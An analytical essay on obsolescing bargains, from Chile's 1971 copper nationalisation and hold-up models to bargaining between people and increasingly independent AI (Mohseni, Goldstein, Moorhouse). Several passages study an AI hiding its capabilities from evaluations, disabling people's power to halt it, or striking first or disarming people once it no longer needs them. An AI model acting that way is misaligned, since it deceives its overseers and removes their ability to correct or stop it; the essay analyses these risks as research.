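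The dispute was about compensation. The amendment based it on each mine's book value, meaning the value in the company's tax accounts, but let the president deduct "excess profits" going back to 1955. Allende set the limit at 12% of book value a year. He described this as a goodwill gesture, since his advisers had calculated 10%. Edwards reports the results, here in millions of dollars:

| Mine | Book value | Excess profits | Other deductions | Compensation |
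|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuquicamata (Anaconda) | 242.0 | 300.0 | 18.5 | −76.5 |
| El Salvador (Anaconda) | 68.4 | 64.0 | 6.0 | −1.6 |
| El Teniente (Kennecott) | 318.8 | 410.0 | about 219 | −310.4 |

The excess profits came to $774 million, and by this calculation the companies that had lost their mines owed Chile almost $390 million. Kennecott protested that its supposed excess profits of $410 million were larger than the $253 million it had received in total from El Teniente over the period. Most of the other deductions at El Teniente came from cancelling an increase in the mine's book value that both sides had accepted for the 1967 sale. Chile's state copper company, Codelco, also used the old, lower value to calculate Kennecott's profit rates, which put them above 100% for three years in a row. Edwards recalculates the compensation with the agreed book value and a limit of 14%, which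 the amendment would have allowed. Chile would then have owed between $85 million and $182 million for the three mines, depending on how they are valued.

Edwards also argues that some of the "excess" was payment for the risk of expropriation. Suppose a company earns 11.6% in safe countries, which was Kennecott's average worldwide return by his estimate. In a risky country it sees a 10% chance of losing its investment and receiving only half the value in compensation. It can then expect to keep 95% of its money and profits, and to do as well as in a safe country it needs

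1.116 ÷ 0.95 = 1.175

That is a return of 17.5%. Edwards puts it at 22%, but his formula gives the lower figure. By this reasoning, applying a 12% limit retroactively took back the companies' reward for bearing a risk just as the risk came true.

Chile's independence by then can be roughly estimated from its output. Moran's 1973 article puts output in 1971 at about 712,000 tonnes, 13% more than in the companies' best year, but the plan under private management had been 1,054,000 tonnes. The ratio of actual to planned output suggests that θ was about two-thirds, which is probably too high because costs per tonne reportedly rose substantially under state control. A CIA memorandum on the takeover also noted that the companies' investment programme was nearly complete. Chile had therefore waited until the companies had little left to contribute, and it inherited new capacity that it had not built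 alone.

Anaconda got 65% of its copper from Chile and Kennecott only 25%, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Gall, in the magazine *Dissent*, called Anaconda "virtually defenseless" after it had financed a $150 million expansion. Kennecott had prepared for a seizure by involving outsiders who would also lose from one. For example, a US government agency had insured about $85 million that Chile owed Kennecott. Eden and colleagues, following Moran, report that such alliances won Kennecott nearly full compensation, while Anaconda got none.

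That contrast is overstated. Moran puts Kennecott's compensation at $93 million or more ($80 million plus interest), but Kennecott claimed it was still owed about $178 million for its remaining share of the mine. After the coup of September 1973, the military government wanted good relations with the United States and settled with both companies. Anaconda received $253 million of the $325 million it claimed, and Kennecott received $68 million of $276 million. Kennecott's alliances probably helped it collect earlier, but Anaconda, which lacked such alliances, recovered a larger share of its claim in the final settlement.

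### When a host keeps its word

A simple model can show how much a company can keep without a court to protect it. Suppose a mine yields y each year after running costs. Under the agreement, the host takes a tax t and the company keeps the rest. If the host seizes the mine, it can produce θy a year without the company, but it pays a one-off penalty P, such as lost aid or damage to its credit. Let δ be the host's *discount factor*, the value today of 1 that it will receive next year. An impatient host has a low δ. A tax of t every year, starting now, is worth

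t + δt + δ²t + … = t ÷ (1 − δ)

Seizing the mine is worth θy ÷ (1 − δ) − P. The host keeps the terms only if they are worth at least as much:

t ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ θy ÷ (1 − δ) − P

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives the condition

t ≥ θy − (1 − δ)P

The term (1 − δ)P is the penalty expressed as a yearly cost. If δ = 0.9, a penalty of 200 deters the host as much as a loss of 20 every year. With y = 100, the results are:

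| Host's independence (θ) | Least tax the host accepts | Most the company can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 |

As a share of output, the most the company can keep is

1 − θ + (1 − δ)P ÷ y

The first part, 1 − θ, is how much the host still depends on the company. The rest is the yearly cost that the company, or someone acting for it, can impose on the host. If the host no longer needs the company and the company cannot make seizure costly, it can keep nothing, regardless of its contract.

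These figures are upper limits. If the host can reopen the talks, an equal split of the surplus leaves the company with half as much. The condition also implies that if the parties fix the tax at 50, the host gains by breaking the agreement once θ passes 0.7. A company that foresees this will want to recover its costs before then, which is one reason to ask for very favourable terms in the early years.

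A penalty deters a host only if the host can avoid it by keeping its word. In September 1970, ten months before Chile nationalised the mines, President Nixon's government planned to keep Allende out of office. According to the CIA director's notes, one aim was to "make the economy scream". Allende could not have escaped that hostility by leaving the mines alone. An American law of the 1960s, the Hickenlooper Amendment, had a similar weakness. It required the president to suspend aid to countries that seized American property without paying. Thomas and Worrall report that the United States formally applied it only once, against Sri Lanka in 1963. Sri Lanka then nationalised almost all the remaining petrol distribution facilities, because it had no more aid to lose.

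Insurance has a more ambiguous effect. The US government insured Kennecott and Anaconda, which gave it a financial reason to press Chile for compensation. But Resources' *Expropriating the Foreigner* warned that insurance could make investors less careful and host governments less restrained, since American taxpayers might cover the loss.

### Obsolescence without learning

The condition above is only an illustration in the spirit of Thomas and Worrall, whose model works differently. In their model, the company invests every year, and the host can confiscate a whole year's output at any time. If the host does this, the company never invests again. In the main version, the host cannot run the project alone, so θ is 0 throughout. They still found that the company's expected future returns decline over time, as Vernon had observed.

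If the company offers the host little at first and a great deal later, the host has less reason to confiscate the investment. As the later payments come closer, the host has more to lose by confiscating, so the company can safely invest more, which benefits both sides. In the best agreement, therefore, the company starts with a small investment, increases it as the host's stake in the future grows, and pays the host mostly at the end. The company's decline is then part of the agreement and doesn't mean that anyone has broken a promise.

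In one of their examples, output is zero in half of all years, and δ is 7/8. Investment begins at about a quarter of the efficient level and reaches that level after three good years. The host receives nothing in the first two good years. If δ is below two-thirds, investment never reaches the efficient level, because an impatient host would be too tempted to confiscate it immediately.

Patience thus makes Thomas and Worrall's host more trustworthy, whereas in the earlier illustration it made the host less so. The difference comes from what seizure brings. If the host gains one year's output and loses everything afterwards, a patient host will hold back. If it gains the mine for good and pays a single penalty, a patient host will accept the penalty. One can combine the two cases by letting the host confiscate a full year's output and then produce θy a year alone. With no other penalty, it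 keeps the terms only if

t ≥ (1 − δ)y + δθy

When θ = 0 and δ = 0.9, the host needs a tax of at least 10 out of 100. When θ rises to 0.9, it needs 91, and even a perfectly patient host would need 90. The prospect of a long relationship therefore protects the company only to the extent that the host would still need the company.

The company may not carry out its threat to stay away for good after a confiscation, because both sides would gain by starting again. When Thomas and Worrall allowed for this, investment still grew over time and payments were still delayed, but in their example the host had to be more patient for investment to reach the efficient level.

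If this model applies to AI, people could release computing power or legal permissions in stages, with each stage depending on how well the AI systems, or the companies that own them, had kept to the terms of the last. This works as long as the other side wants another stage and cannot provide it for itself. An AI system that could design and build its own successors would need no further stages from people. By the same reasoning, agreements that promise people a constant share of output forever may not last. A share that starts high and declines on a schedule might last longer, because the party gaining power would have less reason to break the agreement, but people would end up with a smaller share.

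### The political bargaining model

Critics of Vernon have mostly objected that he made the company's decline look inevitable. Kobrin accepted that outcomes depend on bargaining power but found no built-in tendency for bargains to obsolesce in manufacturing. In a study of Mexico's car industry that Eden and colleagues discuss, the government was strongest before the foreign companies arrived, because they wanted access to the Mexican market. The companies' power grew after they arrived, as local suppliers and other firms came to depend on them.

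Eden and colleagues therefore propose a more general *political bargaining model*. They keep Vernon's idea that the result depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints, and they still measure a resource by how much the other side wants it. But they drop the assumptions that the main bargain takes place when a company enters the country and that its terms must then worsen for the company. In their model, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies that affect an industry, from taxes to trade rules. The two sides' goals differ but need not conflict; for example, a government that wants a competitive economy may see a foreign company as a partner.

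The model also includes parties that Vernon's two-sided story leaves out. Trade agreements and investment treaties limit what a government can do, while unions, consumers and campaign groups put pressure on it. Earlier contracts restrict both sides. For example, a government that has made promises to one group of companies may be unable to offer the same to another. Rival companies also affect the bargain. Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, describe how the three big American carmakers were already insiders in Canada when Honda, Toyota and Hyundai set up plants there in the 1980s. The newcomers forced a new round of bargaining, in which the established companies had to deal with the government and defend their privileges against other foreign firms.

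Vernon's theory is a special case of this model that applies if the two sides' goals conflict, the company cannot move its assets, and the host can learn to replace it. Eden and colleagues say such cases are rare but do occur, and cite Russia and Venezuela as governments that had recently turned on foreign companies.

This broader model describes more cases than Vernon's but predicts less, because its many goals, resources and constraints can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Vernon made a testable claim that the terms will turn against the company as the host learns. Most of the counterexamples contradict his claim that this is the normal course of events, but they are consistent with the mechanism behind it. Companies that kept bringing new technology kept θ low, and companies with strong local allies gave the host more to lose by acting against them, so the condition for keeping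 terms still held in both cases.

The Mexican case may be especially relevant to governments that hope to tax or regulate AI companies once their data centres are built. If local businesses come to rely on a company's AI, they may lobby for the company, as Mexico's suppliers did for the carmakers. In that case, the government could have the most leverage before it grants permission to build.

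## The case for fixing terms while people are still needed

A government that has not yet approved a data centre can ask for a share of the revenue or a right of inspection, because the company still wants the permit. Supporters of early agreement think people in general are now in a similar position and can ask for terms that nobody will need to offer them later.

The commitment problem is the obvious objection, but in the best version of the position it is a reason to hurry. People need leverage to set up anything that will hold a stronger party to its word, so they should do this while they still have it.

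### The most that an indifferent AI would leave to people

Mohseni gives this argument a precise form. His model has one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the remaining 1 − x. People's payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. More resources always help people, but each addition helps less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) at a productivity of 1, which gave them 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Mohseni uses this as his benchmark and asks whether people end up above it. If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, people reach 0.63 with only a fifth of them, because 5 × ⅕ = 1.

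The AI's capability, κ, is the amount it can produce of whatever it wants from one unit of resources. As long as people receive enough to keep their labour and institutions going, the AI produces κ(1 − x). Below that level, its output falls to a fraction θ of this amount, where θ is its independence. If talks fail, the AI has all the resources but no human help, so it produces θκ minus any damage people can do. Mohseni writes this damage as γκ, where γ is the AI's cost of conflict as a fraction of its full potential output.

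Suppose the AI cares nothing for people. It will then agree to leave them a share x only if

κ(1 − x) > θκ − γκ

Dividing by κ and rearranging gives

x < 1 − θ + γ

People can therefore stay above the benchmark only if the share they need is below 1 − θ + γ. If they need a fifth and can do no damage (γ = 0), exchange can be enough only while θ is below 0.8. The share that sustains human work must also be below this limit.

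| Productivity of resources in human hands (s) | Share people need | Limit on θ if γ = 0 | Limit on θ if γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | none |

The condition does not depend directly on capability. An AI that becomes a thousand times more capable gains a thousand times as much from human cooperation, but it could also produce a thousand times as much without people. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people, as well as how capable the AI is. Greater capability still matters indirectly, because it shrinks γ if the damage stays fixed.

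The table also shows that the more productive AI makes the resources people hold, the smaller the share they need and the longer exchange can last. But at θ = 1 people can rely only on threats, and if they need a fifth of the resources, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's potential output. An AI in that situation would be better off if people did not exist, so it would have good reason to look for ways to disarm them.

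This limit has the same form as the most that a mining company could keep from a host state, with γ replacing the yearly cost of the penalty for seizing the mine. In a related result, Opp (2008) found in *Expropriation Risk and Technology* that when a government can confiscate everything without legal consequences, companies can sustain an investment only if the government's own technology is sufficiently inferior to theirs.

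### Falling below the benchmark while AI still needs people

The limit is the most people could get, and they may settle for much less. In Mohseni's model, as the AI's bargaining weight approaches its maximum, people end up with either what they would have if talks failed or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is larger.

Suppose again that people need a fifth of the resources and would lose half of what they had before AI if talks broke down. Suppose also that the AI can produce nothing without them, so θ = 0. The AI would give up almost everything rather than lose their help. But people would accept any deal that gives them a payoff above 0.32, which takes only about 8% of the resources. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people therefore get about half of what they had before AI.

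Mohseni also follows one possible path on which capability rises a thousandfold and independence rises from 0.1 to 1. People need a third of the resources on this path, so the benchmark becomes unreachable once θ passes two-thirds. They already fall below it when θ is about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power and the harm people would suffer from failed talks also rise. The exact point depends on how fast he assumed both would rise.

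Mohseni then solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. An agreement that left both sides better off than they would be alone was possible in 62% of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37%. That share was 99.6% where independence, the AI's bargaining power and people's losses from failed talks were all low, and 4.1% where all three were high. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities, but they suggest that if people wait to fix terms until AI barely needs them, it will probably be too late.

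### Why people might stop a change that would benefit both sides

The commitment problem can also hurt the AI. Mohseni adds a second period to his model. People and the AI first reach an agreement, and people then decide whether to halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI. If they halt it, both sides keep their first-period payoffs. If they let it continue, the two sides bargain again with the AI in a stronger position.

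A simple example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the first agreement splits the resources equally, resources in human hands are three times as productive as before AI, and the AI's capability is 2. In the second period, resources in human hands would be ten times as productive as before AI, and the AI's capability would be 100. But the AI's independence would be 0.9, so it would leave people at most a tenth of the resources.

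| Outcome | People's share | People's payoff | AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People halt the transition | 50% | 0.78 | 1 |
| It continues, and something binds the AI to leave people 20% | 20% | 0.86 | 80 |
| It continues, and nothing binds the AI | at most 10% | at most 0.63 | at least 90 |

Both sides prefer the second row to the first. But without a binding promise, people expect the third row, so they halt the AI, and it produces 1 instead of 80. Mohseni proves that people would never make such a wasteful halt if the AI could commit in the first period to giving them a share later. An AI that expects people to halt it therefore has its own reason to want a binding agreement.

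In one of Mohseni's examples, people halt wastefully in 65% of the possible second-period situations if the AI is indifferent to them. The figure rises to 86% if the AI cares about them moderately, because such an AI gives people a very good first agreement, so they have more to lose by continuing. The problem disappears only when the AI cares about people almost to the exclusion of its own goal.

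People can get better terms before the transition than after it. In the table's example, while people can still halt the transition, the AI would rather leave them any share up to 99% than stay at an output of 1. After the transition, it will leave them at most 10%. People could still ask for a binding device then, but they would be bargaining over its terms from a weak position. Mohseni adds that any such device has to bind a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Early leverage can secure better terms on paper, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will know how to build a device that lasts.

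People also need to know when to use the power to halt. Mohseni considers a rule under which people halt any AI they find highly capable. If hiding its capability takes little effort and evaluations often fail to detect the deception, a capable AI will hide it, even if it cares about people. People could then fail to notice that their leverage was about to end. He recommends against basing the decision on capability alone. This seems another reason to settle terms early, since people would not have to identify the last safe moment.

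### What the model derives and what it assumes

Mohseni derives the limit 1 − θ + γ, as well as the damage done by unequal bargaining power and the wasteful halts. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will become more independent and bargain more strongly, people will lose more if talks fail, and the harm people can do will shrink relative to the AI's output. He accepts that new kinds of human work might keep appearing, in which case θ might never get close to 1. The limit holds however the two sides divide the gains, but the figures for actual bargains depend on the Nash bargaining solution.

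One assumption probably makes the model too pessimistic about people. If talks fail, it credits the AI with what it could produce from all the world's resources, and people have no way to hold on to any of them unless γ includes what the AI fails to take. Suppose people could keep a share r. The AI alone would then produce θκ(1 − r), and with no other damage the limit would become

1 − θ(1 − r)

With θ = 0.9 and r = 0.2, an indifferent AI would leave people up to 28% of the resources instead of 10%. Secure possession of land and power stations may therefore protect people about as well as the ability to go on strike.

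The model also assumes, too optimistically, that humanity is one party that can halt the transition whenever it chooses. A company or country that stopped would have to worry that its rivals would carry on. If no one can stop all the developers, no one can offer an AI system the choice between binding itself and being halted. People may need agreements with each other before they can use their leverage over AI.

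### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Such agreements might also be easier to reach early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Before it, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Afterwards, the winner would no longer have this reason to share. Similarly, almost all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who later see a chance to seize it will resist restrictions that would prevent it.

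MacAskill and Moorhouse describe other opportunities that could close early. Governments are currently setting rules for autonomous weapons that may influence how many drones they build later. Treaties take years to negotiate, and even very capable AI might not speed this up much. Machine learning researchers could jointly refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. They will lose most of this influence once AI has automated their research, just as Vernon's mining company lost its power once the host had learned its skills.

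Politicians have made the same argument about other technologies. Eisenhower (1960), in *Address Before the 15th General Assembly of the United Nations*, proposed that no country should claim sovereignty over celestial bodies or put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union had only just begun to launch satellites, and no country yet had interests in space to defend. He said that "barriers to agreement are now lower than they will ever be again".

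Eisenhower also recalled a missed opportunity in 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. This example fits the argument less well, because only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. Although the technology was new, both governments already knew who was ahead, so there was little of the uncertainty that makes these deals attractive.

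The same reasoning applies to the public and the owners of AI. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies should promise to donate part of any extremely large profits before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the gross world product, 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion. It owes

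1% × $2.412 trillion + 20% × $2.32 trillion = $488 billion

for that year. But if the company thought in 2019 that it had only a 1% chance of ever reaching this point, the promise would have cost it little. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, assuming that the company would pay the same amount every year from then on and discounting at 10% a year. Discounting those payments from 2060 to 2019 actually gives about $1.1 billion, but that is still tiny compared with $488 billion a year.

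There may also be a legal reason to sign early. Managers have a duty to act in the company's interest, and American courts judge a donation by its expected cost when the managers agreed to it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time but later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. By the same logic, managers would find the clause much harder to justify once enormous profits were likely. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a company that owed so much would look for loopholes or break its promise, and they admit that the clause alone probably can't prevent this.

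### A worked example: the United States and China

Fin Moorhouse calculates what such a deal could be worth in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Suppose the United States and China are competing for a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one country to take control of nearly all future resources. The winner will have 10,000 units of resources and the loser will have 1. Each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so its payoff is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. A country with a probability p of winning can expect

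4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

A guaranteed 10^(4p) units would be worth just as much to it. At even odds, this is 10², or 100 units. Both countries would therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100, and an equal split would give them 5,000 each. Giving each side its minimum of 100 leaves 9,800 of the 10,000 units as the gain from agreeing.

| Probability that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Gain from a deal |
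|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

Both countries would accept an equal split as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning. If the United States had a 99% chance, a deal would still be possible, but it would demand at least 91% of the resources.

Waiting makes the expected gain smaller even if neither side expects the odds to move in its favour. If the odds are even today and news next year will move them to 90% for one country or the other, the gain will fall from 98% to 60.2%, whichever country is ahead. The expected gain also shrinks if one country already leads. If the American probability is 90% and could move to 85% or 95%, the average gain falls from 60.2% to about 56%. The leading country may still want to hold out, because its alternative to a deal improves on average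 as uncertainty falls. Moorhouse argues that the weaker country could offer it a larger share to sign now, and that both would still be better off.

The gain depends heavily on how much the two countries dislike risk. If each valued resources by their square root instead of their logarithm, the gain at even odds would be 49% instead of 98%. If they valued every unit equally, there would be almost no gain. A government that mainly wanted to beat its rival might refuse any deal. The argument is most convincing where losing would be disastrous and each extra unit of success adds little, which is plausible for most citizens but less certain for their leaders.

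The winner would still have a strong reason to break even a deal that both countries wanted, since breaking it would yield 10,000 units instead of 5,000. Moorhouse suggests several ways to prevent this. The two countries could grow in proportion and retaliate against small violations, as long as neither could win by a single sudden move. They could also keep the ability to disable each other's systems, or merge important functions so that each relied on the other, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. In Mohseni's limit, mutual vulnerability keeps γ high and merging keeps θ low. These measures would work by preserving leverage after the signing, and might fail if one side could build a decisive technology in secret.

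Two other suggestions rely on AI. Each country could hand some decisions to AI systems built to enforce the deal against its own government, or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to deter both. Moorhouse thinks governments might find such arrangements too strange or untested. He is unsure whether a deal on this scale would work, though he is more hopeful than not. A shorter agreement, renegotiated in stages, would be easier to sign. But the stronger country would get better terms at each renegotiation, so both might race to get ahead as the expiry date approached.

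Moorhouse also considers deals between individuals. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if AI makes the world rich and 10 if it does not, with both outcomes equally likely. Bob dislikes risk, while Annie doesn't mind it. If Bob promises her 30 units in the good case in return for 8 in the bad one, he ends up with 70 or 18 and she ends up with 130 or 2. Bob now values his prospects as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6, and Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Once the outcome was known, whichever of them had to pay would have no reason to agree. However, courts in most common-law countries generally don't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, so people might be unable to make such deals about a future windfall.

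### Safeguards against signing too soon

People who agree to terms before they understand what they are giving up may regret it badly. Moorhouse's example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. A similar mistake with AI could be harder to recover from, because people might no longer be able to earn the money back by working.

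Moorhouse therefore proposes several safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. People might have to pass a demanding test of whether they understood the deal. A court, or an AI model that both sides had agreed on, could later void the deal if one of them had seriously misjudged it given what was knowable at the time. A cap of perhaps 10% on the share of their future resources that people could commit would keep their losses from a mistake small. Society could also restrict what the winners did with their gains, for example by forbidding them to build weapons.

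Some of these safeguards would weaken the agreements they are meant to improve. A party that has grown stronger would have every reason to claim that it misjudged the original terms, so it could use a power to void deals to escape its commitments. Moorhouse's condition that the mistake must have been visible at signing helps only if the stronger party can't influence the judge. The 10% limit would restrict how much protection people could buy as well as how much they could lose.

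All of Moorhouse's deals are between people or states, with AI as the source of the wealth and possibly as a judge or enforcer. Extending the argument to AI systems with aims of their own would be difficult. Mohseni's model treats the AI as a single party that is equally aligned in both periods, but a system that accepted terms today would probably not be the one that held power later, and its successors might not consider themselves bound. Agreements among people could still make it easier to stop or slow AI development together, which would strengthen their bargaining position if they ever had to negotiate with such a system.

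## The case for keeping control instead of relying on promises

Mohseni's binding devices and Moorhouse's enforcement schemes are meant to make a stronger party keep its word. People who would rather keep control doubt that anyone can build such a mechanism in time. They conclude that people should keep what AI systems and their owners need rather than trade it for a share of future output.

### The commitment problem in numbers

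The usual account of the commitment problem comes from research on war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger can't commit to the terms its rival would need to stay at peace.

Suppose two states are dividing territory that yields 100 a year. If they go to war, the winner keeps all of it for good, but the war destroys a fifth of its value, leaving 80 a year. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning this year and a 30% chance from next year onwards. If it fights now, it can expect

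0.7 × 80 = 56 a year

and the rising state can expect 24. Both would therefore prefer a permanent split of 65 to 35. But from next year, the rising state could expect 56 from a war, so it will demand at least that much and leave its rival 44 or less. Even if it gives up the whole 100 this year, the declining state will get 100 once and at most 44 a year afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth at most

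100 + 0.9 × 440 = 496

while fighting now is worth 560. The declining state attacks, although the split of 65 to 35 would have been worth 650 to it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a commitment problem*, showed that the same condition explains several kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus. In the example, the rising state's prospects from war improve by 56 − 24 = 32 a year, while peace saves only 100 − 56 − 24 = 20. If Δ is the change in the chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys, sufficiently patient states fight when

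Δ(1 − d) > d

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning climbed from 30% to 70% over four years instead of one. The rising state could let the declining state take everything for those four years and 44 a year after that. This would be worth about 633 to the declining state, more than the 560 it could expect from fighting, so the two could stay at peace.

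Neither state in this example is mistaken about the other or especially greedy. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it expects no attack. He cites 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria could not have held a stronger Russia to that promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

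### Goldstein on power shifts between people and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this reasoning to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He expects their power to grow unusually fast because more data and computing power predictably improve AI systems, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems can help improve their successors. Sudden jumps are probably the most dangerous, because they leave no time for the gradual concessions that kept the peace in the four-year example.

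People might then attack early to prevent the shift, or AI systems might strike first because they expect an attack. Keeping the power to halt an AI protects people, but it also gives the AI a reason to disable that power before people use it.

Some bargains are hard to make because the agreement itself would shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Fearon suggests that the Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in any bargain over whether an AI may improve itself or must accept an off-switch. He argues that there is no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement gives the AI more power.

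This seems too pessimistic. Fearon notes that such disputes lead to war only if the parties can't divide the object into small enough pieces. People could perhaps allow an AI a small improvement and then see how it behaves. The harder problem is that people may not know in advance how much power a given improvement will add.

Goldstein's main remedy for power shifts is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow and to rule out AI systems that improve AI. The four-year example supports this, although people would first have to agree to enforce the limit on developers. He also suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they gain more from peaceful trade, giving them their own territory, and including them in democratic institutions. As Mohseni objects, trade rights help only while the AI still gains from trading with people. The argument for including AI systems in democratic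 institutions relies on the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, which comes entirely from states run by people.

Goldstein deliberately leaves out AI systems vastly more powerful than people. He compares that case to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side has so little to lose that a theory of costly war no longer applies. His remedies are therefore for the period before such systems exist, which may be short.

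### Ownership, instalments and hostages

Fearon mentions that a rising state could also avoid preventive war by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. For AI, those sources include chips, electricity and permission to deploy. People could keep these under their own control in several ways.

One way to keep control is through ownership. A contract for computing time can't list every use an AI might make of it, and under the ownership theory, whoever owns the data centre decides what the contract leaves open. People would therefore rent out chips and sell electricity, but keep ownership of the chips, factories and power stations. The threat to cut off electricity works fastest, because a data centre needs a constant supply. Chips keep running without their maker, so control of the chip factories mainly limits growth.

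However, ownership depends on someone to enforce it. Mohseni points out that if laws still protected people after they lost their leverage, the enforcer would have to be another AI or a constraint inside the AI. People would then need the enforcer to care about them.

Another method is to invest in instalments, so that the other side always has more to lose by breaking its word. In the model from Pitchford and Snyder's *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (2004), a seller makes a series of ever smaller investments, and the buyer repays each one because it would otherwise lose the later ones.

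Take the earlier supplier, which had to spend 60 on equipment so that it and its customer could produce 100. Suppose the supplier can split the 60 into parts, each part adds output in proportion, and the customer repays only what the supplier has spent. The customer then gains two-thirds of a unit on each unit of spending still to come. It repays a first instalment of i only if

i ≤ ⅔ × (60 − i)

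which means that i can be at most 24. By the same calculation, each later instalment can be at most 40% of what remains, so the next two are 14.4 and 8.64. After five instalments the supplier has spent about 55 of the 60, and it has never had more than 24 at risk. A first instalment of 30 would fail, because the customer would save 30 by not repaying and lose only 20.

This protection would unravel if the customer knew which instalment was the last. It would also weaken as the customer became more independent. In this example, if the customer could produce 20% of the remaining output alone, at no extra cost, the largest safe first instalment would fall from 24 to 15. At 40% (θ = 0.4), the customer would do as well by defaulting as by paying, so no instalment would be safe, even though the customer would still be far from able to produce everything itself.

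The instalments shrink because less of the project remains after each one. In Thomas and Worrall's model of a foreign investor, the instalments grow because the company can invest every year. AI is closer to that model as long as developers want more computing power each year.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, Che and Sákovics (2004) show, more hopefully, that hold-up need not lead to too little investment if the parties are patient enough and can keep investing until they agree on terms. One intuition is that a partner who expects the investor to add more tomorrow won't settle for a share of today's smaller project, so the investor gains little by holding back. This result is less reassuring when the partner is learning to manage alone, since every delay would raise θ.

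In these terms, a government that approved an AI company's land, power and operating rights for thirty years would be making one very large instalment.

A stronger party can also make a promise credible by giving a hostage, meaning something it would lose if it broke its word. Rulers once sent relatives to live at a rival's court, and Oliver Williamson applied the idea to trade between firms in 1983. A good hostage is valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder, who might otherwise keep it even if the giver had honored the promise.

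AI companies could easily provide hostages, such as a large deposit that a court would release only if they kept their terms. It is less clear what an AI system with its own aims could offer. Goldstein warns that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so there may be nothing to threaten that matches what people could lose. He cites Leo Szilard's 1955 idea that states could publish "price lists" for acts of war, and suggests matching each human city to a computing cluster. Computing power is probably the best hostage because almost any goal requires it. But attacking data centres could also harm people, since some are inside cities and people may depend on the services they run.

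A hostage of fixed size, like any fixed threat, becomes less effective as the AI grows. In the earlier example with θ = 1, people had to threaten more than a fifth of the AI's potential output, so a cluster that provides 30% of it would be enough. If the AI tripled its potential output by building elsewhere, the same cluster would provide only 10%, which is too little.

| Input | What people would own or keep | What they would release in instalments | Possible hostage | When this stops working |
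|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The chips and the factories that make them | New batches of chips | Chips in use that people can switch off | The AI side makes its own chips or already has enough |
| Power | Power stations and grid connections | Electricity under short contracts | Data centres with no other supply | The AI side has a supply that people can't disconnect |
| Permission to deploy | The legal right to refuse | Licences that expire or cover one use | Profits a company would lose with its licence | AI runs beyond the reach of the law, or people depend on it too much to withdraw permission |

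The last row has a problem that the others mostly avoid, which is that people could become unwilling to refuse permission even if the AI side still needs it. Once hospitals and tax offices run on a company's AI, withdrawing its licence might hurt the public more than the company.

### Leverage belongs to whoever controls the scarce input

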